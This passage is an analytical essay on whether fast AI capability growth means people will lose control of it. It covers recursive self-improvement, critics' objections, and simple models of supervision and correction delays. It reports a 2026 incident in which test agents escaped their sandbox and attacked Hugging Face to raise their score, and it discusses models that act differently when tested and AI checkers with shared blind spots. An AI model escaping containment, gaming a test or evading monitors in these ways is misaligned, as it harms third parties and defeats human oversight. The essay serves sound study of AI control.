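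Software development also has delays. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a company that had thousands of good ideas in the first week would still have to wait to see the result. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how much they can improve a model this way.

The need for chips to run experiments could also limit progress. A fixed stock of chips might support very rapid progress if researchers could test ideas on small models. But if they had to use ever larger models, each experiment would need more computing power, and the limited evidence suggests that a software-only explosion would then be impossible. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed.

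The loop could weaken supervision even before AI does all the research. As AI does more of the work, people have fewer chances to notice problems, and in time they may lose the expertise to recognise them. An AI system that has picked up the wrong aims might pass them on to the successor it helps to train. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, also describes how capabilities could improve faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards.

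Outsiders might learn of this late. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their best systems internally first, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff. A company that automated their work could widen its lead and might prefer not to sell the system that did it. A regulator who tested only products on the market would then be testing older systems than the ones doing the research.

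### The warnings of autumn 2026

The AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, put this case to the British government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. Burnham quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed that AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it if nothing changes, but were "highly uncertain". They added that present safety methods have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

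The AI Security Institute tracks the length of computer security tasks that AI can complete on its own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute revised the doubling time in February 2026 to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, for the period since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

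The institute's researchers said it was unclear whether those two models marked a new, faster trend. By the time of the letter, the institute believed that the strongest models released since February were improving faster still, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The feedback loop would shorten the doubling time, but companies could also shorten it by spending more on chips and training, so a shrinking doubling time doesn't prove that the loop exists. The figures also cover a narrow set of tasks and don't describe AI in general. They measure only AI capability, and a claim that capability will outrun oversight also needs some estimate of how fast oversight improves.

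Inc. Russia, a business magazine, gives more of the letter's reasoning. De Zoete and Burnikell thought automated research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, and they saw danger even in partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of AI. The reviewer who can read only 1,000 decisions a month has the same problem, but here the unread work is used to build the next AI system.

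The directors also gave reasons for doubt. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the evidence about automation comes from the developers' own estimates.

Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that what kept her up at night was the speed of the technology relative to governments and other institutions that have to respond to it. Hawking's comparison was with human genes, which don't have to adapt to the technology as institutions do.

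Some leaders of AI companies now say much the same. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote Chan's paper, which warns that an intelligence explosion could make humanity lose control of superhuman AI and that preparations have to begin before it starts. According to Lebanon24's *Has artificial intelligence become able to develop itself?*, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, with speeding up the release of new models, and said the company did not intend to give up human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that his company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports.

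Company leaders benefit from making their products sound powerful, so their predictions deserve some suspicion. But a company gains less from announcing a delay or signing a paper that asks governments to inspect its research. Leaders also see internal results that outsiders don't.

Some forecasts put very powerful AI only months away. Amodei has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly as early as 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected it by June 2027, as Stix and colleagues note. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

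AI companies already report that AI is speeding up their research, as Tadepalli notes. This speed-up is necessary for the feedback loop but not sufficient, because AI may make people twice as fast while new ideas become more than twice as hard to find. Chan and colleagues judged in September that AI had not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, though they thought the newest systems were probably getting close.

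## The case that faster hardware does not threaten control

Some critics of the argument think machines will not improve as much as it requires. Others expect the improvement but do not consider it dangerous. Still others deny only that greater capability causes people to lose control of machines.

### Machines without understanding or will

The AI specialist Mark Bishop replied to Hawking's 2014 warning in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. He conceded that the runaway progress Hawking feared would eventually follow if a program could reproduce every aspect of the human mind, but he gave three reasons for thinking that no program can.

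Bishop argues first that computers lack understanding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions about a story and get sensible answers back, yet the man understands none of it. Bishop thinks a computer is in the same position. He also argues that computers lack consciousness. If running a program were enough to make a robot conscious, he reasons, consciousness would be everywhere, even in a cup of tea, because one can match the changing states of almost any object to the steps of a program. Finally, he agrees with the physicist Roger Penrose that mathematicians see the truth of some statements in a way that no step-by-step procedure can reproduce.

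Philosophers still dispute all three arguments, but the question of control depends little on who is right. The answers from Searle's room are sensible whether or not the man understands them, and if they were payment orders, the money would still move. Only the argument about mathematics suggests a limit on what machines can do, and the evidence there is against Bishop, since AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He could reply that they do it without insight, but that would mean such proofs don't require insight.

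Other critics accept that machines may be intelligent but deny that they have motives. Samuel had told Wiener in 1960 that a machine has no will, and the psychologist Steven Pinker developed the point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and doesn't supply the end. In his view, people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because evolution gave them both, but engineers can build intelligence without that drive. He also found it incoherent to imagine a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his 2014 essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, thought people were mistaking real progress on particular problems for progress towards a machine with intentions. He saw no reason to worry about malevolent AI for the next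 few hundred years.

The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* applies this objection to a July 2026 incident. During an automated cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from their closed environment and reached the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts machine-learning resources, possibly because stolen credentials would help them "win" the test. The article argues that words such as "agents" and "messages" make statistical pattern generators sound like independent minds, and that AI companies profit from this impression.

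The complaint about vocabulary may be fair, but the incident is also the best reply to the objection, because we can explain what the programs did without assuming they have a will. The test rewarded a high score, and breaking into a website looked like a way to get one. This kind of harm requires only a badly specified task and enough ability to find an unwanted way of doing it.

The same reply applies to Pinker's point about stupidity. A system trained to raise a score might represent its makers' wishes accurately and still raise the score, just as a tax adviser can know what the legislature intended and use the loophole anyway. Hugging Face did contain the breach, so this was far from an irreversible loss of control.

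The Conversation's reply to Hawking had made the general point that computer systems could go out of control without consciously taking over, and might be so fast that people would struggle to repair them or even turn them off. Bishop, a member of a committee that campaigns on robot weapons, similarly worried that poorly designed autonomous weapons, set against each other, could rapidly turn a dangerous situation into a catastrophe. He thought they were dangerous because they were *not* intelligent. Bishop therefore rejects Hawking's account of how disaster could happen but accepts one that looks much like Wiener's.

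### Growth that runs into limits

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that Kurzweil was wrong to predict that machines would overtake people by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning. Fast hardware isn't enough, because human-level AI also needs software. To get the software, researchers must either understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Copying a brain also requires understanding it, since a scan doesn't reveal how the parts behave. Allen and Greaves argued that this understanding comes slowly because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, a pattern they called the "complexity brake".

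AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves offered too little evidence about rates of progress. Slow progress and a lot of remaining work don't show that researchers will miss a particular date unless someone measures both the rate of progress and the amount of work left. Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that Allen had ignored the arguments in his book.

Cannon (2011) gave a more useful reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, pointing out that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scanning. Today's language models were developed differently, but they support his general point, since their developers didn't have to explain the brain to build them.

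If Allen and Greaves had been right, Samuel's hope that control would grow with understanding would have had good support. Cannon's route is uncomfortable for control because it bypasses that understanding.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the view that self-improving machines will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the growth after that, for five reasons.

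Thorstad first argues that defenders of the hypothesis bear the burden of proof. They have to show that growth will stay fast while intelligence increases a thousandfold or more, and many quantities grow quickly for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites projections that it will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, although it doesn't show at what point growth will slow.

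His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers have also needed more and more research to keep Moore's law going. He adds that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because good ideas get scarcer no matter who is looking for them.

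Thorstad is right that research gets harder, but better AI software, unlike a new drug, enlarges the AI workforce that can do the research. The ratio r in Chan and colleagues' model already compares that gain with the growing difficulty, and Thorstad himself notes that many defenders of the hypothesis include the difficulty in their models.

Bottlenecks also limit acceleration, as Thorstad points out. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. A project that takes 100 days would still take at least ten. Someone who predicts a thousandfold acceleration therefore has to show that no important part of the process resists speeding up. But even a tenfold acceleration would be serious for a supervisor, who would face ten years' worth of change in one year. Thorstad's point is therefore a strong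 argument against an intelligence explosion, but a much weaker one against people falling behind.

His fourth reason is physical limits. The best circuits use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, these heat up as makers pack them closer together, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are strong reasons to expect slower growth in computing power per chip, but they do less to restrain the software feedback loop.

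Thorstad's fifth reason, the most damaging to Hawking's original argument, is that doubling a computer's speed does not imply doubling its intelligence, or anything close to it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

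However, whether growth looks straight or exponential depends partly on the scale. In chess, a 400-point rating lead gives a player odds of about ten to one (ignoring draws), and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one. If a program's rating climbs in a straight line, its odds against any fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially, and the task horizon is a reasonable candidate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it doubles every seven months. The task horizon isn't a measure of intelligence either, and the estimate doesn't show how much extra computing power each doubling took.

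Thorstad then turns to the two best-known philosophical defences. One, by Chalmers, assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supports this with the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in intelligence over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines.

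Bostrom's defence has a formula:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ resistance to improvement

If design effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence, I, and resistance to improvement stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that resistance falls as the machine improves, in proportion to 1/I. The rate is then proportional to I², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. He bases the falling resistance on Moore's law, assuming that computers doubled in capacity under a roughly constant research effort. But the effort rose steeply, which suggests that resistance was growing, as Thorstad argues. His criticism seems right, and it removes the main historical evidence for Bostrom's explosion. It doesn't affect later estimates of r, which use other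 data.

Thorstad says that anyone who predicts a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion has more to prove, though he doesn't claim that the danger would vanish. Slower growth gives people time to react and rival projects time to compete. Less powerful machines might be unable to cause a permanent disaster even if they tried. If the threat is far off, safety work done now may not suit the machines that eventually arrive.

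These objections do not apply to Wiener's argument, which never relied on growth. Thorstad's demand for an explanation of how catastrophe would happen still applies, because the owner of the bottle factory in Wiener's example could recover from his mistake.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) bases the objection about limits on the historical record. It found no case of sustained, open-ended self-improvement by a machine in the sixty years since Good described an intelligence explosion. Experiments produced gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. According to the paper, human researchers originated every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025. Training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell smoothly, with no sign of the acceleration that an explosion would produce. Yearly research spending had risen since 2020 from $52 billion to a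 projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on a widely used exam for AI models had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

Some of this evidence was weak even in 2025. El Louadi calculated losses from the growth in training compute rather than plotting measured ones. His formula assumes a smooth decline, so his curve could not have shown an acceleration even if there had been one. The exam scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit.

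The claim about loss is now out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss at OpenAI had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. El Louadi's description of current models as "narrow" is also out of date. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, with several colleagues, criticised the announcement in detail in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, noting for example that the "single prompt" behind the system ran to many thousands of lines. Yet they accepted that it added to mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

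The claim that people originate the new methods has held up better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and the better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Faster-falling loss does not demonstrate self-sustaining improvement either, because loss can also fall faster when people spend more or have better ideas. El Louadi conceded that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration, and loss, at least, began falling faster within months.

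### Control without matching the machine

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so the previous objection matters little to their argument. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but stayed under their control. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

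Narayanan and Kapoor's essay breaks the fear of losing control into two steps. The first is that greater capability gives AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change the world, and the second is that greater power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that powerful systems have the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent the first step, because a machine can be extremely capable and still have little power if people don't give it any.

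They expect people to hand over power slowly. Factories had electricity for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how their employees worked. The essay reports that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Among about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

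Organisations that hand work to AI can limit what it is able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that engineers already use over having a person approve every action. They argue that the person would become a rubber stamp, or the company would lose to a competitor that didn't require approval. For example, a company can control an AI system that pays its bills without needing its accountant to be faster or cleverer than the system. It can restrict the system to approved suppliers, which computer security specialists call "least privilege". A circuit breaker can stop all payments if the total passes $50,000 in an hour. The bank can hold each payment for a day so that the company can reverse it, and the accountant can audit a sample every month.

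The essay's answer to Wiener is that superhuman speed rarely matters. In the few jobs that need it, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers give the fast part to a narrow automatic device and people stay in charge of the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks resemble chess, where a human partner can do little better than accept the computer's moves. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Anyone can check these predictions, and a clear failure of either would weaken their case considerably.

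Kapoor and Narayanan partly acknowledge a gap in their account of adoption. In May 2026, they wrote that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology. A system can also misbehave before anyone has adopted it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during a test. AI companies can also use a new system in their own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. The essay also leaves out military AI, the application that worried Wiener and Bishop most.

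*AI as Normal Technology* also relies on systems having to perform well in minor tasks before they are given important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws because someone had asked it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would soon be taken out of use. This screening should catch machines that are clumsy or too literal, but it works less well on a machine that behaves differently when it detects a test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that AI gets better at detecting deception as it gets better at deceiving, and that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals.

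One argument is that supervisors improve along with the machines because they can use the same machines. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. If the supervisor's tools double in capability whenever the supervised system does, the gap between them need not grow. This is probably the best single answer to the five-step argument, in which human supervision improves slowly.

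But Thorstad's bottleneck argument also applies here, and this time it supports the pessimists. Suppose tools instantly do nine-tenths of a reviewer's work and the last tenth needs her own judgement. She can then handle ten times as many decisions as before. Better tools won't raise that number, so if the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, she will fall far behind. To keep up, she could let the tools pass her just the risky or uncertain cases, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but her supervision would then be only as good as the tools' choices.

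AI checkers may have the same faults as the system they check, especially if developers built both from the same model or trained them on similar data. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one dangerous action in a thousand. If they share a blind spot, they all miss the same 10%, so the second and third checkers catch nothing more and only give people false confidence. Real checkers would probably fall between these extremes, and only experiments can show where.

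Narayanan and Kapoor write that having simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones can reduce the problem. A payment cap, for example, shares no faults with a language model and needs no understanding to work. But it stops only harms that someone anticipated, and a simple checker won't detect a subtle flaw in code it can't analyze.

Other critics doubt that people will keep the supervising role. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) asks why AI could not do anything a person can do, including managing other AI systems. If managers hand that work over because AI does it more cheaply, the result could be the passive kind of loss of control, in which nobody makes the decisions any more. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a separate reply with almost the same title, objects that a gradual start doesn't prove that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. These objections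 show that the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe isn't guaranteed, but neither shows that people can't bring it about.

In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) expects self-improving AI to accelerate science and technology enormously, but holds that human control over the process will be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability". For Erden, that choice depends on designing a new kind of AI. Today's neural networks are hard to interpret and tend to lose what they learned before when developers train them on a new task. Erden would replace them with systems that grow out of separate modules arranged in levels, much like a living organism or well-organised software. Specialists could then inspect and change one part at a time, even if no single person understood the whole.

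This offers little reassurance about the AI that people use now, which Erden describes as opaque and inherently hard to control. A good design alone would also not make control a choice, because competing companies would be tempted to use opaque systems if the readable ones turned out weaker or more expensive. Erden points to some early systems built on these principles, but they are far from showing that the approach can match the leading models.

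### Growth, danger or the link

The critics disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with Hawking. Bishop is grouped below with those who deny the growth, but he worries more about harm than some who accept it.

| Critic | What the critic denies | What the critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Growth: computers will never have all human mental abilities | Autonomous weapons could threaten humanity |
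| Brooks | Growth: machines with intentions are centuries away | Progress on particular problems is real |
| Allen and Greaves | Growth: AI will not reach the human level by 2045 | Hardware may keep improving |
| Thorstad | Growth: intelligence will not keep accelerating over orders of magnitude | Machines may approach human intelligence (for the sake of argument) |
| El Louadi | Growth: nobody has observed self-sustaining improvement | AI already concentrates power and displaces workers |
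| Pinker | Danger: intelligence brings no wish to dominate | Machines can be intelligent |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The link: people can limit the power of capable machines | Capability will probably keep rising |
| Erden | The link, if developers adopt a readable design | Present systems are hard to control |

People can doubt that faster hardware threatens control and still fear the consequences of AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect superintelligent AI within a few years and think its operators will be able to control it. They fear that the first country or company to build it could disarm all the others with little loss to itself, leaving only a few people in control of the AI.

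## What must be added before a doubling time implies loss of control

Even if machines keep doubling in capability for years, it doesn't follow that people will lose control of them. A doubling time describes only how fast capability grows. Control also depends on how well people supervise the machines, what the machines have the power to do, and whether anyone can repair the damage when something goes wrong.

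Two simple, illustrative models show where these other facts enter the argument. Their numbers are meant to make the arithmetic clear, and the results are not forecasts.

### Two quantities that double at different rates

In the first model, capability doubles every 5 months, which is close to the AI Security Institute's estimate for computer security tasks. Supervision doubles every 24 months, a figure not based on any measurement. Over five years, capability doubles 12 times, growing 4,096-fold, while supervision doubles two and a half times, growing less than sixfold. The ratio of capability to supervision therefore grows by a factor of 2^9.5, or about 720.

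This calculation assumes that supervisors gain nothing from better machines. If each doubling of capability also multiplies supervision by √2, a 41% increase on top of its own slow growth, the ratio of capability to supervision grows only about 11-fold in five years.

If s is the share of each capability doubling that also strengthens supervision, the ratio after t months has grown by a factor of

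2^[(1 − s) · t/T₁ − t/T₂]

where T₁ is the doubling time of capability and T₂ is supervision's own doubling time. The ratio stops growing when s equals 1 − T₁/T₂, which is about 79% in this example. Above that share, supervisors catch up.

| Share that also strengthens supervision | Growth of the ratio in five years | Long-run course of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 720-fold | doubles every 6 months |
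| 50% | about 11-fold | doubles every 17 months |
| 79% | none | stays the same |
| 90% | falls to about 0.4 of its starting value | halves every 46 months |

The share matters more than supervision's own doubling time. With no help from AI, the ratio would still grow 128-fold even if supervision doubled every 12 months instead of every 24. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that supervisors can use the same machines implies a share close to 100%. If the bottleneck argument is right, the share would fall over time, because the work that only people can do would come to limit the rest.

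Extra effort helps less than one might expect. If a company with no help from AI tripled its supervision overnight, the ratio would return to its old level in ten months, though that time could still be very useful to people who had a plan for it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found a related result for the case where a fixed share of effort goes to oversight. In the long run, the exponents in their growth equations determine whether oversight keeps up with capability, and the size of the share matters only if those exponents exactly balance.

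Both doubling times in this model are fixed. When growth accelerates, "doubling time" becomes ambiguous, as Li and colleagues show with the feedback loop from Chan and colleagues' paper. If a doubling time of 4.5 months describes the initial growth rate, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months because growth keeps speeding up, and the equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. The earlier figure of 19 months applies only if the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months.

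It is also hard to tell from past progress whether a doubling time is fixed. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish steady from accelerating progress. For improvements of 10% each, and a 5% chance of mistaking either pattern for the other, their formula gives about 29, by which time the software is some 16 times as good as at the start. The formula assumes the observer knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be. Real observers know neither, so they would probably need longer.

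### Why the gap needs a threshold

A ratio of 720 only compares how much computing power and supervision have each grown since an arbitrary starting date. The two have no common unit, so the ratio doesn't mean that supervision is 720 times too weak. A bank may process 700 times as many payments as it once did with a fraud team that has only doubled. Whether this is dangerous depends on how many fraudulent payments get through and whether the bank can recover the money.

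*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a similar "capability-control gap" as a difference instead of a ratio, and acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of either capability or control. It also notes that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and that a gap that hasn't changed for years may already be unsafe.

The five-step argument therefore needs a threshold, a level of the ratio at which people begin to miss serious errors or catch them too late. Suppose that supervision fails when the ratio reaches 10 times its present value. That takes 21 months with no help from AI and 57 months with a 50% share. If supervision instead fails at 100 times the present value, it takes 42 months and 114 months. With a share above 79%, the ratio never reaches either threshold. Someone who knows the exact doubling time of capability, but neither the share nor the threshold,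 can't say whether supervision will fail in two years, in ten years or never.

### Correcting a growing error after a delay

The second model comes from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. It describes how supervision can fail when a correction comes too late.

Let x be the size of a deviation, meaning how far a machine's behaviour has moved from what people want. It could be the number of invoices that a payment system gets wrong each week. Left alone, the deviation grows at a rate a. People push back in proportion to its size, but their correction takes effect after a delay d, so it reflects the size that the deviation had some time ago:

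dx/dt = a · x(t) − k · x(t − d)

Here k is the strength of the correction. Without a delay, any k larger than a will shrink the deviation. With a delay, people can also fail by correcting too hard. They keep correcting a deviation they have already fixed, push the machine too far the other way, and then overcorrect again.

A longer delay d narrows the range between a correction that is too weak and one that is too strong. When a × d is 0.5, the correction strength k can be anywhere from 1 to about 2.5 times a. When a × d is 0.9, k must be between 1 and about 1.17 times a. Once a × d reaches 1, no value of k works.

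The doubling time of the deviation is 0.693/a, so keeping a × d below 1 requires a delay shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. People therefore have up to about 26 months to put a correction into effect if the deviation doubles every 18 months, and about 7 months if it doubles every 5. Engineers also want a margin for error, and a textbook rule of thumb is to keep a × d below about 0.3, which would allow less than 8 months in the first case and about 2 in the second.

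This formula needs the time a deviation takes to double. Hawking's 18 months can't be used for that, because he was talking about the speed and memory of computers. Doubling the number of transistors in a lift's control chip doesn't double the distance from the floor at which the lift stops. A deviation might grow along with capability in some cases, for example if each AI system passed its faults on to a more powerful successor, but that is a separate claim and would need its own evidence.

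In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture he first gave in 1989, the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) illustrated the effect of growth rates by balancing a stick on end. A long stick is easy to balance by hand, a shorter one is harder, and a very short one is impossible. The person reacts equally fast each time, but a shorter stick falls faster. By Stein's formula, the lean of a 120-centimetre stick doubles about every 0.24 seconds once it starts to fall, and that of a 30-centimetre stick about every 0.12 seconds. Reaction delay causes the same trouble for Wiener's driver, although nothing in her case doubles.

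One way people can get around the limit is to predict how large the deviation will be when the correction arrives, and correct for that size. With a perfect forecast, they could cope with any delay. But an error in today's measurement doubles as often as the deviation does, so if the correction takes three doubling times to arrive, the error will have grown eightfold.

They can also hand the correction to a machine, which shortens the delay. The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, was about as unstable as a one-foot stick, and Stein thought no pilot could fly it for long without automatic help. With that help it completed 374 test flights without an accident. Because the pilot's life depended on the controller, the X-29 carried three digital control channels and three analogue backups with simpler control rules. The backups used a different design because identical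 channels would share any design error. The same precaution would help with AI checkers that might share the blind spots of the systems they check.

People can also stop the machine altogether, which the formula doesn't cover. Someone with a working off switch only has to use it before the damage becomes permanent. If damage becomes permanent once a deviation has grown a thousandfold, and the deviation doubles every 5 months, she has about 50 months to act, compared with 7 months for gradual correction. She must still notice the problem and be able and willing to switch the machine off.

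In another respect, the formula is too optimistic, because it assumes that people can always meet a larger deviation with a stronger correction. Suppose faults in a system grow by 10% a week and a team can fix at most 100 a week. The team gains ground if it starts with 900 faults, since 90 new ones appear that week, but if it starts with 1,100, 110 appear and it falls further behind every week, however quickly it reacts. Stein regards it as a basic fact about unstable systems that limited corrective power can recover only from limited deviations. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 after its control system commanded faster movements than its control surfaces could make.

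The reactor's growth rate alone doesn't explain the Chernobyl disaster. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. Stein estimates that in the final seconds the power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, so it doubled in less than half a second. He compares controlling this to balancing a ten-foot stick, which is much easier than balancing the one-foot stick he compares to the X-29 aircraft. But even at full speed, the control rods went in too slowly, and they had too little effect. Automatic shutdown also has to be hard to turn off. The operators had disabled shutdown circuits that, in Stein's view, would have saved the plant.

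### Why faster does not mean more intelligent

The argument's second step is that more computing power makes machines more capable, but this may mean only that they do the same work faster. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion is logically possible without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) compares two kinds of speedup in thought experiments about minds that live inside a computer simulation. If faster hardware speeds up the minds and their simulated world equally, the minds make the same decisions as before and notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If it speeds up only one mind, that mind has more time to think between events, and its decisions should improve, at least up to a point.

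How much faster computing improves a machine's performance depends on the task. In tic-tac-toe, a player who already plays perfectly gains nothing from thinking faster. In chess, a program that searches more positions usually finds better moves. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Doubled computing power is therefore weak evidence of better thinking until someone measures what the machine does with it.

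A system can become too fast to supervise even if its intelligence stays the same. Hutter imagines outsiders who record a fast simulated society and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. If a system worked 250 times as fast as its supervisor, she might understand everything in a replay of one working day, but watching it at her own speed would take her about a working year.

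*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on AI at or above the human level, cites the computer scientist Toby Walsh's version of Vinge's fast-thinking dog argument, but adds that a large difference in speed would make such an AI very hard for people to control. Chalmers argues that a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Faster computers are therefore a more direct reason to worry that people will react too slowly than to worry that machines will outwit them.

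### The missing premises

Neither fast growth nor fast operation leads to loss of control without further conditions. The five-step argument leaves out at least four:

1. The machine's aims or errors conflict with what people want. A very fast machine that does what people want gives them nothing to correct.
2. The machine has the power to act on the conflict. A program that can only recommend a payment needs somebody to make it, while a program with access to the account doesn't.
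3. The harm becomes impossible to undo before people can correct it. A bank can reverse a mistaken transfer, but nobody can recall a missile after it has hit a city.
4. No automatic stop or limit prevents the harm in time. A spending cap works just as quickly whether the person who set it is awake or asleep.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a longer list of conditions for AI that acts on its own, including persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as well as capability, autonomy and access to outside systems. According to the paper, not every case requires all of these, because a person can do great harm with an AI system that has hardly any autonomy. It also treats each step towards a catastrophe as needing its own evidence. Passing a difficult exam, for example, doesn't show that an AI system would resist being switched off.

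None of the four premises includes a doubling time. Growth affects the third most directly, because a deviation that doubles quickly leaves people less time before the damage is permanent. Growth could also make the other premises more likely. Companies have more reason to give a capable system access to their accounts than to give it to a useless one, and a company that fears its competitors may remove a safety limit that slows its system down. The premises are therefore not independent, and multiplying four separate probabilities could make the danger look smaller than it is. But each of these effects depends on how people respond to growth, and they could respond differently.

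### Fast machines under control, and control lost slowly

The five steps don't establish their conclusion, and calculators are a counterexample. They have long done arithmetic faster than anyone can do it or check it in real time. Yet nobody has lost control of a calculator, because it can only display a number and wait for the next input.

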